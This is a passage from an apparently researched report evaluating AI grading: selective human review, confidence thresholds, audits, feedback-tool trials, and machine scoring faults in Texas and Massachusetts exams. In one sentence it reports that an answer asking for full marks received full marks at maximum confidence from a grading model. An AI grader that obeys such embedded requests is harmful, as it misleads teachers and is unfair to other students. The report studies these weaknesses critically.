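| CHiL(L)Grader | Data mining, 131 answers | 35% | QWK 0.88 among accepted marks |
| CHiL(L)Grader | Engineering | 45% | QWK 0.84 among accepted marks |
| CHiL(L)Grader | School science, new questions | 36% | QWK 0.76 among accepted marks, its best result |
| CHiLLER | Data mining, 180 answers | 84% | 82% of accepted marks identical to the teacher's |
| Git study | 1,056 answers | 80% | 94.0% agreement among accepted marks |
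| Git study, eight models agree | 1,056 answers | 61% | 97.8% agreement among accepted marks |

**CHiL(L)Grader** adds a fourth step, which is to train the model further on the tutor's corrections and a selection of older answers. The older answers keep the model from forgetting what it has learned. Without them, one version's QWK fell from 0.86 to 0.03. In their summary, Raikote and colleagues report marking 35% to 65% of answers automatically at a QWK of at least 0.80. Their detailed results support 35% on data mining and 45% on engineering. No result at that QWK comes near 65%, the upper end of their target range, and the school science answers never reached 0.80.

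The QWK of 0.88 also comes from only 46 accepted answers, marked out of 5, 8 or 10. About five of those marks were off by at least two, so a tutor would probably not call this expert marking, whatever the QWK. The confidence values were still informative, since the marks on the 85 rejected answers were on average about three times as far from the human marks as those on the accepted answers.

CHiLLER's coverage of 84% is much higher, but it counts only the answers used in the test. The exam had 976 answers. The researchers used 657 teacher-marked answers to adapt the model and another 139 to set its temperature, which left 180 for the test. A teacher working this way would have marked 796 answers before the system marked any on its own, then another 29 that it referred back. The system would have marked the other 151, or about 15% of the exam. A smaller first batch might be enough, and the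 system's share would be larger in an exam with thousands of students, but the researchers tested neither.

The Git study used answers to nine open questions from a bachelor's course on Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Netresearch reported the results in *When AI Grading Should Hold Back* on its blog, which also promotes its grading product. Eight models marked the answers with two versions of the prompt. When the system accepted a mark only if all eight models agreed, agreement with the human label rose from 94.0% to 97.8%, but coverage fell from 80.0% to 61.0%.

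The looser rule accepts about 845 marks, of which 51 differ from the human label, and the stricter rule accepts about 644, of which 14 differ. The stricter rule gives tutors about 200 more answers to read and avoids accepting 37 marks that differ from the human label, or one for every five or six extra answers. That seems worth the extra reading for an exam, but not for weekly practice questions.

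*Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) measures how **SURE** (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation) affects students' grades and tutors' time. The study used the work of 46 students on a programming course at the University of Amsterdam. The course had 130 questions, some on code and others on data science or psychology. Three small OpenAI models marked each answer 20 times. Four of the researchers had marked the answers while being timed, and the most common human mark counted as correct. When the models' agreement fell below a set threshold, a simulation replaced their mark with one from a randomly chosen human marker.

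The researchers set the threshold at 0.7 on the first assignment and tested it on the other four. With the three models pooled and human review, 85% to 91% of assignment grades fell within the range of the human graders' results, compared with 26% to 56% when the pooled models marked everything. The largest remaining gap from that range was 0.4 points on the ten-point Dutch scale, whereas one student would have been 3.2 points outside it without review. Graders saved 26% to 58% of their time, depending on the assignment and the grader.

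The best of the three models, used alone, saved 78% to 87% of the marking time, but only 52% to 80% of grades were in the human range. The model often gave the same wrong mark in nearly every run, so its errors stayed above the threshold. Pooling the models helps because a different model is less likely to make the same mistake.

A later test with larger models shows that poor markers can still help find errors. GPT-5 alone put 78% of course grades in the human range before tutor review and 87% after it, while saving 93% of the tutors' time. Korthals and colleagues then combined GPT-5 with two much weaker models. Together, the three put only 24% of grades in range before review, but they disagreed so often that tutors reviewed far more answers. After review, 96% of grades were in range, and the time saved fell to about 40%.

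The simulation overstates the benefit of human review for two reasons. First, the replacement marks came from the same people whose marks defined the correct range, so sending more answers to them was almost bound to bring grades closer to that range. Second, those people had marked independently, whereas a tutor who sees the machine's mark on a flagged answer may leave it unchanged.

### Errors that confidence misses

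Repeated runs measure how consistent a program is, and a program can be consistently wrong. In the study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of decisions, yet about a quarter of the majority decisions were wrong. Even if every split vote had produced a wrong decision, more than half of the errors would still have come from unanimous votes. No threshold for agreement between runs can catch those errors without sending every decision to a person.

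Biases are a serious problem for confidence measures because they tend to affect every run in the same way. A model that gives informal essays two marks too few will do so on the first run and the twentieth, with high confidence each time. Similarly, a program that compresses marks and gives a First-class essay 64 on every run appears certain of the mark. On the 761 psychology assignments, marks changed little between runs and stated confidence was uninformative, so selective review by either method would have accepted many of the largest mistakes.

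None of the four systems was tested on essays. A program can be clearly right more often on short answers and code, so the systems' coverage figures are a poor guide to what a history department could expect.

Students can also cause confident grading errors on purpose. When the CHiLLER researchers wrote an answer that asked for full marks, a version of the model with too little training on the course gave it full marks with the highest possible confidence.

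AI grading can be less accurate on new questions even when nobody is trying to cheat. Before any corrections, CHiL(L)Grader's base model had a QWK of 0.71 on new answers to data mining questions it had trained on, and 0.37 on questions it hadn't seen. Its confidence can also be a poor guide to which marks are right. On the school science answers, all from new questions, accepted marks had a QWK of 0.76 after the first round of corrections, 0.41 after the second and 0.72 after the third. A tutor who had checked the first round and trusted the second would have accepted 43% of the marks in that second round, even though they were much less reliable.

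Changes to the course or the software have similar effects. A temperature fitted to earlier years of the data mining course made CHiLLER overconfident on the 2025 exam. In the Git study, rewording the prompt changed the balance between wrong passes and wrong fails. Netresearch recommends repeating the audit after each prompt change.

The threshold may rest on too few answers. Suppose a tutor marks 100 answers to set it, and the program is confident about 40 of them and wrong about one of those. The observed error rate among accepted marks is 2.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. If the tutor tried five thresholds and kept the best, 2.5% is probably too optimistic as well. The CHiLLER test has a milder form of the small-sample problem. It caught nine of the 12 large errors, but with so few errors the true share could be from about 43% to 95%.

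### Checking a random sample of accepted marks

Once the system is running, the tutor sees only the answers the software sends for review. In the invented example, they would find that about a fifth of the marks on those answers are wrong. They couldn't tell from this whether the software is good at finding its own mistakes, because the rate would be the same whether 18 or 80 of the marks accepted without review were wrong.

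Complaints won't reveal the error rate among accepted marks. A student who gets two marks too few may ask for the answer to be marked again, but hardly anyone will report getting two too many. The only way to learn that rate is for someone to re-mark some of those answers.

The sample has to be random, because a tutor who picks out odd-looking answers will miss the fluent wrong ones and can't calculate an error rate. The tutor also has to mark the answers without seeing the machine's marks, since the sample is meant to catch errors that look reasonable.

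Suppose the tutor marks 60 of the 600 accepted answers. If 18 of the 600 are wrong, the sample will contain about two of them on average, and there is a 15% chance that it will contain none. A sample with no errors is therefore encouraging, but the error rate could still be almost 5%. To show that the rate is probably below 3%, the tutor would need a sample of nearly 100 with no errors, and to show that it is probably below 1%, well over 200. Including the 400 answers already sent on, a tutor who audits 60 would read 460 answers, less than half of the total.

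For subjective responses, a difference between the tutor's mark and the machine's doesn't prove that the machine is wrong. The department needs to know how often two of its own tutors would differ on the same kind of answer. It should also look at the direction of the differences, as well as their size. If the tutor nearly always marks the best answers in the sample higher than the machine does, the program is compressing marks, even if each gap is small enough to defend.

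An audit also needs a rule for what to do about the errors it finds. If the tutor finds four errors in 60 accepted marks and corrects only those four, about 36 errors probably remain among the other 540. A department could decide in advance that if the tutor finds more than two errors, it will raise the threshold or have people mark all the accepted answers.

Systems that keep learning depend on audits even more. After each round of corrections, CHiL(L)Grader resets its temperature by comparing its confidence with the human marks for answers it accepted. The researchers already had those marks, but in a live exam they would have to come from an audit sample, because nobody would otherwise mark the accepted answers. Raikote and colleagues write that using the system with real instructors would require no changes, but it would require at least adding this audit.

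The sample can also show whether some students are less likely than others to get a human reader. Korthals and colleagues saw no obvious pattern of this kind but left the question to future research.

### Has anyone decided an accepted mark?

In the example of 1,000 answers, 600 marks take effect without anyone reading the answers. A person chose the threshold and perhaps audited a sample. One could argue that this is enough human involvement, since nobody rereads each multiple-choice paper either, yet the teacher who wrote the answer key is responsible for the marks.

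Setting a confidence threshold differs from writing an answer key. An answer key gives the right mark for every possible response, so the teacher who wrote it can tell any student why they lost a mark. A threshold sets only how confident the program has to be. The tutor who set it at 0.8 would still have to read a student's essay to judge whether the student weighed an objection.

Selective review therefore has a person check the 400 flagged answers but not the other 600. Korthals and colleagues argue that SURE fits the European Union's requirement for human oversight of AI grading, because instructors keep control of the ambiguous cases. That is reasonable for the flagged answers. For the accepted ones, oversight consists of the threshold, the audit and the student's chance to ask for a human mark. This may or may not satisfy the law, but it is more accurate to call those marks machine decisions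 under human supervision.

How much this matters to a student depends on whether the program is accepting short answers or a whole essay. Suppose an exam has ten short questions, coverage is 60%, and confidence on one question is unrelated to confidence on the next. All but about six students in 1,000 would then have at least one answer read by a person. On a single essay with the same coverage, 60% of the class would receive a mark for work that nobody had read.

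## Does assistance save time or improve marking in real courses?

The time savings from selective review came from simulations. In two randomised trials, researchers timed teaching assistants marking real coursework. Using AI did not make the assistants faster, but it led them to write more comments.

Claims that a tool "improves marking" often combine four outcomes: the time each script takes, agreement with an expert's mark, the quality of the comments, and what students learn. One can improve while another stays the same or gets worse. A tutor may finish sooner by checking less, and a student may follow a good comment, hand in a better essay and still be unable to use the idea in an exam.

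### The FeedbackWriter trial

In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested the FeedbackWriter tool with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. For one of the course's two writing assignments, students analysed a policy such as a tax on farms' water use, and for the other they found a market failure in a recent news article. They revised their first drafts after receiving comments from their teaching assistant. The rubric had about 35 items that an essay either met or missed, such as explaining that consumers and producers both bear the burden of a tax.

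For each item, the tool used GPT-4o in three steps:

1. It finds the sentences in which the student tries to address the item and highlights them in the essay.
2. It judges whether the essay meets the item, giving its reason first. Every required element has to be present and correct.
3. It drafts a comment. This is praise if the essay meets the item, and otherwise a question that points to the gap without giving away the answer.

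For example, when a student had discussed only how the tax affected consumers, the draft comment contained a question about who bears the burden and a suggestion to think about both sides of the market.

The assistant could move the highlight, reverse the judgement, or insert the drafted comment and edit it. They could also ask for another draft, use a comment the instructor had saved from earlier semesters, or write their own. The comment boxes started empty, so an AI comment reached a student only if the assistant inserted it. The judgements were already filled in, so an assistant who agreed with one didn't have to do anything.

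Lu and colleagues randomly assigned the assistants, along with their class sections, to a version with AI or one without it for the first assignment, then swapped the groups for the second. Both versions had the same layout, rubric and saved comments.

The assistants handled 703 drafts with the AI and reversed 11.3% of its judgements. The paper also reports an average of 2.83 reversals per draft, which would make the share about 8%. About half of the assistants' 6,121 comments began as AI drafts and 22% as saved comments, and they edited 806 comments after inserting them. They asked for a new AI draft of a comment only 230 times, because they found it easier to fix comments by hand, and they moved a highlight 11 times.

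| Outcome | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per first draft, assignment 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per first draft, assignment 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
| Average score, first draft | 47% | 50% |
| Average score, final draft | 69% | 67% |
| Average score, later quiz | 59% | 56% |
| Marking time | About the same | About the same |

### Time per script

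FeedbackWriter's logs show that the AI didn't reduce the time between assistants' first and last actions on each essay, though each comment probably took less time because they wrote many more of them. In interviews, the assistants still said the AI saved time, and one called marking "much quicker" with it.

That makes it hard to rely on savings reported in a questionnaire. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, the experienced teachers rated the system's efficiency at 4.4 out of 5, but the paper gives no timings. The teachers had also marked every essay unaided before seeing the AI's scores, so timing them couldn't have shown how long marking takes when those scores are available from the start.

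*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in an advanced machine-learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. Written comments were optional and had historically been rare. The teaching assistants first graded an answer and clicked a button to mark it finished. For a random half of the answers, they then saw a comment drafted by OpenAI's o4-mini, which they could use, edit or ignore.

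Assistants spent 10.6 seconds longer per answer on the comment stage when they saw a draft comment, or about 18 minutes over 100 answers. They may have spent much of this time writing comments they would otherwise have skipped. But checking the drafts also added work, and one assistant said it took longer to proofread a draft and make sure the problem it described was real.

*Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) found a possible time saving on longer questions. It tested a system in which some LLM agents prepare the rubric, two mark the answer, one settles disagreements, and one rates confidence in the result. Fourteen primary-school mathematics teachers in Singapore could mark each answer themselves or look at the system's mark. On questions worth three or four marks, using the AI with a step-by-step explanation took less time than marking alone. On questions worth one or two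 marks, marking alone was fast.

However, the teachers chose which answers to give to the AI, so they may have kept the easy short ones for themselves. If they also gave it the easier long ones, some of the time saved was due to the choice of answers and not the AI. All 14 teachers worked for Geniebook, the education company that funded the study and employs two of its three authors.

The largest savings should come from letting machine marks stand. Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, did this in four undergraduate classes with 271 students. For each short-answer question, the instructor marked and commented on about ten randomly chosen answers. GPT-4 then marked the rest, using those answers as examples in its prompt. Students received a mark and personal written feedback on every answer, and could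 ask for a person to mark it again. Instructors marked 12% of the 3,080 answers by hand, and the published procedure doesn't require them to read each of the others before releasing its mark.

Marking 12% of the answers is almost certainly quicker than marking all of them. Heinrich and colleagues report large gains in productivity, but they didn't time anyone. A fair comparison would include the time spent writing a prompt for each of the 48 questions and copying the results into the course website. It would also account for what the instructors would have done without AI, which the researchers think was to set more multiple-choice questions and fewer written ones.

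Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pensieve Grader*, report that their company's product cuts marking time by 65% on average. Pensieve marks handwritten work in science and mathematics courses, and has processed more than 300,000 answers at over 20 institutions. This is a developer's account of its own product, and the 65% comes from a formula:

time with Pensieve = average time per answer × (all answers − correct high-confidence marks)

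The formula assumes that an instructor spends no time on a correct high-confidence mark. The instructor is also supposed to find and fix the roughly 5% of high-confidence marks that are wrong, but can't know which these are without looking. Suppose there are 1,000 answers that each take a minute to mark, and 650 get a correct high-confidence mark. The formula gives a marking time of 350 minutes, a saving of 65%. If the instructor spends 15 seconds checking each of those 650, the saving falls to 49%, and at 30 seconds it falls to about 32%. The formula also leaves out the time spent correcting sample marks to calibrate the system.

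### Agreement with an expert's mark

Of these studies, only *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* compares the same people's accuracy before and after they saw AI marks. The trainee teachers' QWK rose about twice as much as the experienced teachers', which fits the idea that novices have more to gain. But with only 15 markers in all, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper also says that assistance raised the trainees to expert level, because their assisted marks were not significantly less accurate than the experienced teachers' unaided marks. With so few markers, this is weak evidence that the two groups were equally accurate.

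The experienced teachers contributed most on the essays that the system marked with low confidence. Their assisted marks on these essays reached a QWK of 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the trainees and 0.55 for the system's more detailed marking method alone. A department that assigns these essays to novices because they have AI help would therefore be relying on that help where it is weakest.

Uma and colleagues provide little evidence on this question. Their system matched the agreed marks better than human markers did on questions worth three or four marks, but they don't report whether teachers marked more accurately with the system than without it. Their study also included no novices, and the 14 teachers had 12 years' experience on average.

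The political science trials compared AI marks with instructors' marks only indirectly. The published analysis includes no answers marked by both, so it can't show how often they would have agreed. Heinrich and colleagues instead tested how well a student's results on other questions predicted the mark on a given answer. These predictions would be less accurate for AI marks if they contained much more random error than instructors' marks. Overall there was no significant difference, although AI marks followed students' other results less closely in two classes and more closely in one. The test wouldn't detect a program that gave everyone the same few extra points.

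Students asked for a new mark on 1.4% of answers, and the rate was 0.9 percentage points higher when an instructor had marked them. That is encouraging, but nobody complained that a mark was too high, so generous AI marking would also reduce requests. Only one request led to an important change, which corrected a person's mistake in copying the model's output into the course website.

In the FeedbackWriter trial, scores varied less between assistants when they had the AI. They may have applied the rubric more accurately, as several of them believed, or they may all have moved towards the same AI judgements, whether or not those were right.

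Mahinpei and colleagues avoided that problem by showing the draft comment only after the assistant had chosen a grade. The assistants reported that they would have lowered the grade on 3.9% of the answers for which they saw a draft, or about 55 answers. Some said the draft had pointed out a mistake they had missed. No expert checked whether the lower grades would have been right, but the result suggests that a draft comment can serve as a second check on a grade without influencing the first decision.

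### Quality of comments

The strongest evidence for assistance is that it leads tutors to comment on more answers. In the machine-learning course, seeing a draft raised the share of answers tutors commented on by 10.8 percentage points, to about 32%. The main benefit was that students got feedback they would otherwise have missed.

Three experts from the course also compared 105 pairs of comments. In each pair, the comments were on two answers with the same score, and a tutor had written one with an AI draft and the other without. The experts didn't know which was which. They preferred the comment written with AI in 65 pairs and the other in 4, and had no preference in 36. Most preferences were mild, usually because the preferred comment was more specific. Students rated both kinds almost identically for usefulness, at about 3.5 out of 5.

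The assistants used the drafts less as the semester went on. When an answer had a draft, about 60% of their comments used it in the first homework, compared with 34% in the fourth. One assistant said they stopped reading the drafts near the end, when the work just had to get done. The assistants also commented less often over the semester, both with and without AI, but the gap between the two remained.

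In the economics course, Lu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate the comments. It rated 89% of those written with AI as actionable, compared with 76% of the others, and 93% as helping students work out the answer for themselves, compared with 82%. It also rated them as more supportive in tone. The difference in accuracy was small, at 98% against 96%. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 100 comments. But the tool had been instructed to give guiding questions, specific advice and praise, so the ratings partly measure whether the tool followed its instructions. The comments written with AI were also nearly twice as long, and the ratings don't show that students needed the extra length.

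The assistants edited the AI's drafts to make them more specific and concise. One student called almond milk and oat milk "substitutes", but the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's question was too general to reveal the problem, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, assistants sometimes replaced several comments with one about the underlying mistake. They also shortened long drafts, because busy students skip long comments.

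The political science students slightly preferred feedback from people. They were 2 percentage points more likely to call the feedback on a test helpful if an instructor had marked at least one of their answers. Among students with lower college entrance scores, the difference was 6 points. This is a crude measure of preference because each rating covered a whole test, and GPT-4 had usually marked most of it.

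### What students learned

Among these studies, only the FeedbackWriter trial tested learning. After adjusting for differences in first drafts, Lu and colleagues found that students who received comments written with AI scored 5 percentage points higher on their final drafts, or about two more rubric items. They report an effect size of 0.5, roughly equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. However, final-draft scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, which gives an effect size of about 0.3, enough to move a student to about the 62nd percentile. They probably calculated the larger figure using the smaller spread that remains after the statistical adjustments.

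A more serious problem is that GPT-4o scored both drafts using the same procedure that produced the suggestions. Suppose it wrongly marks a first draft as failing to explain who pays a tax. The assistant passes on the comment, the student adds a sentence, and GPT-4o now marks the item as met. The score rises even though the original explanation was fine. Students without AI comments had less chance to gain points this way.

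Lu and colleagues used machine scores because the assistants' own scores varied a lot and an expert couldn't mark every essay. An expert checked 60 essays, and GPT-4o's judgements matched the expert's on 84.6% of items. That is reasonable accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the errors favoured the AI group. An expert could test this by scoring final drafts from both groups without knowing which group each draft came from.

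The researchers also gave students an optional quiz on the same economic ideas the day after the final draft was due. Human markers graded it without knowing which kind of comments each student had received. Quiz scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Lu and colleagues suggest that revising an essay gives a student only one chance to practise each idea, which may be too little to affect quiz scores.

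In the trial, students' revisions probably improved, but their results on a separate test did not. Michigan Engineering's article about the trial, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, makes a broader claim than these results support, that the tool can improve learning outcomes.

### What a low override rate means

The Michigan Engineering article also says that the assistants agreed with about 88% of the AI's judgements. However, the logs show only that the assistants left these judgements unchanged, not whether they checked them.

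The expert's check gives a rough idea of how many errors the assistants missed. The expert disagreed with 15.4% of GPT-4o's judgements, and the assistants reversed 11.3%. If the 60 essays were typical and every reversal was correct, the assistants left about a quarter of the disputed judgements in place. If some reversals were wrong, the assistants missed more. However, some of these disputes may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

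Assistants also overrode the AI less as the trial went on, reversing 4.7 of its judgements per first draft on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubrics, which is plausible because they had refined the rubrics with the instructors. But the groups swapped between assignments, so different assistants used the AI on the second, and they may have checked it less carefully. Comparing the AI's accuracy on the two assignments would help show which explanation is right.

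Uma and colleagues already knew the correct marks, so they could measure this directly. They gave teachers a mix of right and wrong AI marks and counted how many of each kind the teachers changed after choosing to see them.

| Explanation | AI's stated confidence | Wrong marks changed | Right marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 57% | 95% |
| Step by step | Low | 62% | 86% |
| Summary | High | 64% | 87% |
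| Summary | Low | 69% | 64% |

With only 14 teachers, the differences between rows are uncertain, but in every row the teachers left about a third or more of the wrong marks unchanged. They might miss an even larger share in ordinary marking, where errors are rarer and teachers can more easily stop looking for them.

These figures also show that an override rate can be misleading. Suppose a program gives 1,000 marks and 100 are wrong. Teachers who behave as in the top row would change 57 of the wrong marks and 45 of the 900 right ones. Their 102 overrides would give them about the same override rate as a perfect reviewer, even though they left 43 wrong marks in place and changed 45 right ones.

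A department can test how carefully its tutors review suggested marks by inserting known errors among them. It needs answers that two tutors have marked independently and agreed on. The software shows a wrong mark for some of these answers and the agreed mark for others. The wrong marks should resemble the software's real mistakes, such as a First-class essay marked at 64, because tutors will notice an absurd mark even if they are barely paying attention. The department then counts how many wrong marks tutors change and how many right ones they keep, and makes sure that no student receives a planted mark.

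A department can also use the test to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a tutor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and correctly changes 18 of the program's other marks. If the real errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, there were about 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 real errors, and about 12 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the tutor's true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%, which would leave between 4 and 32 real errors. The department could narrow this range by planting more errors or combining results from several tutors.

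## What has happened in large exams that use machine scores?

Course trials of assistive grading involve a few hundred students. State and admissions exams involve hundreds of thousands of essays, so even a rare fault can affect many students. Several American exams use machine scores, and they differ most in how much those scores count.

### How much the machine's score counts

A person reads every essay in the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an ETS admissions test for graduate schools. According to *Who grades the GRE essays?*, a help page from the test-preparation company Magoosh, a trained reader and e-rater each score the essay. If their scores are very close, the student gets the average. If not, a second reader scores the essay, and the student gets the average of the two human scores.

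PowerScore, another test-preparation company, wrote that as of 2015 e-rater gave only a "check score" and human readers set the official one. If a reader gives an essay 5 and e-rater gives it 4.5, averaging the two produces 4.75 before rounding, while using e-rater only as a check keeps the score at 5. College Ave's *How is the GRE Scored?* (2026) confirms that the GRE still uses both human review and e-rater. Under either method, if e-rater gives a good essay an absurdly low score, the essay goes to a second reader and e-rater's score doesn't count.

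ETS now relies more on machine scoring for the TOEFL. Both people and software used to score the Speaking and Writing sections, according to Amideast, an education nonprofit. In the format that began on 21 January 2026, an AI engine scores both sections, according to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025). Human ratings train the engine and "provide oversight". The guide doesn't specify what share of answers people score, what sends an answer to a person, or how a test taker can challenge a score.

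TOEFL Resources, a website for test takers, quotes another ETS document: "human raters review a sample of the machine-scored responses". Sabancı University in Turkey tells applicants that both human raters and an AI engine evaluate the answers. Both descriptions could be true of the exam as a whole even if no human rater reads a particular student's essay.

ETS's *Using AI for faster and better scoring* (2024) calls the company's process "human-in-the-loop", but much of the human work it describes is scoring answers to build and check the model. This report uses the term more strictly, to mean that a person must act before a score takes effect.

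In the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), software scores written answers first. The Texas Education Agency says that at least 25% of answers then go to human scorers, whose scores it also uses to monitor the software. According to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for schools, an answer goes to a person if it is unlike those used to build the software or resembles an off-topic answer. The person's score becomes the official one. Answers on which the software has low confidence also go to people.

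In the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), software gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and people score 10% of them as a check, according to the state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grade 10, every essay gets one machine score and one human score.

| Exam | Role of the machine's score | Share a person scores |
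|---|---|---|
| GRE essay | Combined with a human score or used to check it | All |
| TOEFL Speaking and Writing, since January 2026 | Main score | A sample, size not given |
| Texas STAAR | Official score unless a person scores the answer | At least 25% |
| MCAS essays, grades 3–8 | First score, usually the official one | 10% |
| MCAS essays, grade 10 | One of two scores | All |

Other states also use selective review. *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays* (Gibson, 2024) reports that New Hampshire usually sent 15% to 25% of essays to people, but temporarily returned to human scoring for all of them in 2024. In New Jersey's 2026 tests, answers go to people if the software flags them as "unusual" or "borderline", according to Government Technology.

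### The dispute over zeros in Texas

Texas redesigned its STAAR exam in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written questions. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024 with an automated scoring engine. The developers built the engine from 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds. The state's education agency estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

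After the engine began scoring in December 2023, many more students got zero on the essay. According to Defender Network, a Houston news outlet, educators said the agency had not communicated the change properly or run a pilot. They also thought the zeros contradicted the claim that the software scored essays the way people do.

The agency replied that many students who took the December exam were retaking it. It also pointed out that the redesign had changed the essays and their rubrics, which affected scores. According to the San Antonio Report, the agency argued that field tests had shown similar human and machine scores. Districts could ask for more information about their students' answers, and some leaders arranged to review answers that scored zero.

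The number of zeros isn't enough to settle this dispute, because the questions, the rubric and the scoring method had all changed within about a year, and students who retake an exam tend to be weaker than those who sit it in spring. Blind human marks on a random sample of the zeros would have been much better evidence.

A group of districts sued Texas in 2024, partly over machine scoring, and lost in July 2025. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) quotes testimony from Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who sits on a committee that advises the state on its tests. Ho said the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement, not to the scoring system. The court noted in its opinion that a changed score shows that the software and a person disagreed, but not which of them was right.

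### What rescoring requests can show

A parent or district in Texas can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The agency charges $50 but waives the fee if the score rises, and it never lowers a score.

Requests to rescore Texas's STAAR exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026). More than 13,300 reading scores rose in 2026, about 21% of requests. By late July 2025, 28% of that year's requests had led to a change, so districts may now be sending in more doubtful cases.

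These rates don't show that the engine is harsh. Suppose two equally good scorers agree on 60% of answers, and the second gives a higher score on 20% and a lower one on 20%. Under the Texas rule, scores would rise on a fifth of the rescored answers and fall on none, even if the first scores weren't too low on average. Schools also choose which answers to have rescored, and they pick ones whose scores look too low, which raises the rate further.

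Software had given 58% of the scores that were raised in 2026, and people had given 42%. If people first scored about a quarter of all answers, their scores were roughly twice as likely to be raised as the engine's. The engine sends people the difficult answers, and schools may have challenged more of the human scores, so this doesn't mean people were worse markers. But these figures make it hard to blame the software for most of the disagreement.

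The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores, nearly 40% of them by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of rescored third-grade tests. In Dallas's other grades, the share that rose works out to about 30%. An agency official told another district that such discrepancies reflect how much the scoring of writing varies and "are not a function of automated scoring itself". That could explain a one-point difference, but increases of four or more points on so many tests call for a separate investigation of that grade's scoring.

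The third-grade results also show how appeals can supplement selective review, because a teacher who knows the student may question a wrong score that the software gave with high confidence. Dallas submitted its requests in bulk, which revealed a pattern that a few parents' requests would not have.

At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students who had failed their English exam passed it. Some no longer had to take remedial English. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that rescoring also raised the state ratings of 11 districts and campuses.

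But appeals are an uneven check. If each of Dallas's 5,420 tests counted as one appeal, the district paid about $176,000 for the 65% whose scores didn't go up. The school's principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 each. Like other complaints, appeals also miss scores that are too high.

### How Massachusetts gave 1,400 essays the wrong score

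Massachusetts sends out preliminary results from its MCAS tests so that schools can report problems before the results become official. In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores from that spring's tests didn't fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders.

Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in Lowell, reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had a score of 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a 6.

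The district's report led the state's contractor, Cognia, to investigate. Cognia had the affected essays rescored and rechecked the distribution of scores in random batches of essays. The state says it resolved the problem in early August, before families received their reports in the autumn. The public learned of the fault in September, after the television station NBC10 reported it.

*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, reports the state's account that a "temporary technical issue" affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 145 districts. The state hasn't publicly explained what the issue was. Its statement also gives an average of one or two students per affected district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

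The state told Boston.com that people also score 10% of essays to check for discrepancies with the machine. A technical report from the Rhode Island Department of Education suggests why this check didn't reveal the fault. Rhode Island uses the Massachusetts tests, and the contractors score both states' answers in one pool. The scoring company, Measurement Incorporated, uses an engine named after Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade. According to the report, the engine's score is final for the 90% of essays on which it is most confident, and experts score the other 10%.

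Because that 10% is selected for review, it can't serve as a random check on the rest. If the engine gave a good essay a zero with high confidence, no expert would see it. According to the report, the design produced no paired human and machine scores, so the contractors couldn't calculate how well the engine agreed with people during live scoring. This is hard to reconcile with the Massachusetts account, in which the 10% is meant for comparing scores.

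Most of the live checks described in the report are on the human scorers. As in England's exams, about 5% of the answers they receive are hidden checks. If a scorer does badly on these, the company cancels that person's scores. Checking the engine the same way would have taken little extra work, though it might not have caught a temporary fault.

Before the exam, the company tested the engine by comparing human and machine scores on about 300 essays from earlier trials for each question and criterion. QWK ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. But a fault that affects about one essay in 540 would probably not appear in a sample of 300, and this fault may have arisen only after testing. The engine was also set to send any essay that caused a system error to a person, so the faulty scores presumably did not trigger such an error.

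Even a random 10% check could miss such a fault if staff looked only at averages. The sample would contain about 140 of the 1,400 essays, among thousands of ordinary disagreements. If every affected essay had lost six points, the statewide average score would have fallen by only about 0.01. Staff would need a rule to investigate every very large gap, such as a 0 from the machine and a 6 from a person.

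Faults like this affect more scripts than one person's mistakes do, because a single program scores almost everything. If the program scores one type of essay too harshly, it does so for every essay of that type, whereas a harsh human scorer affects only the scripts that person receives. Xiao (2026), in *New Publication*, summarises a study of exams that combine human and machine scoring. The study found that systematic bias caused more error than random inconsistency in the machine.

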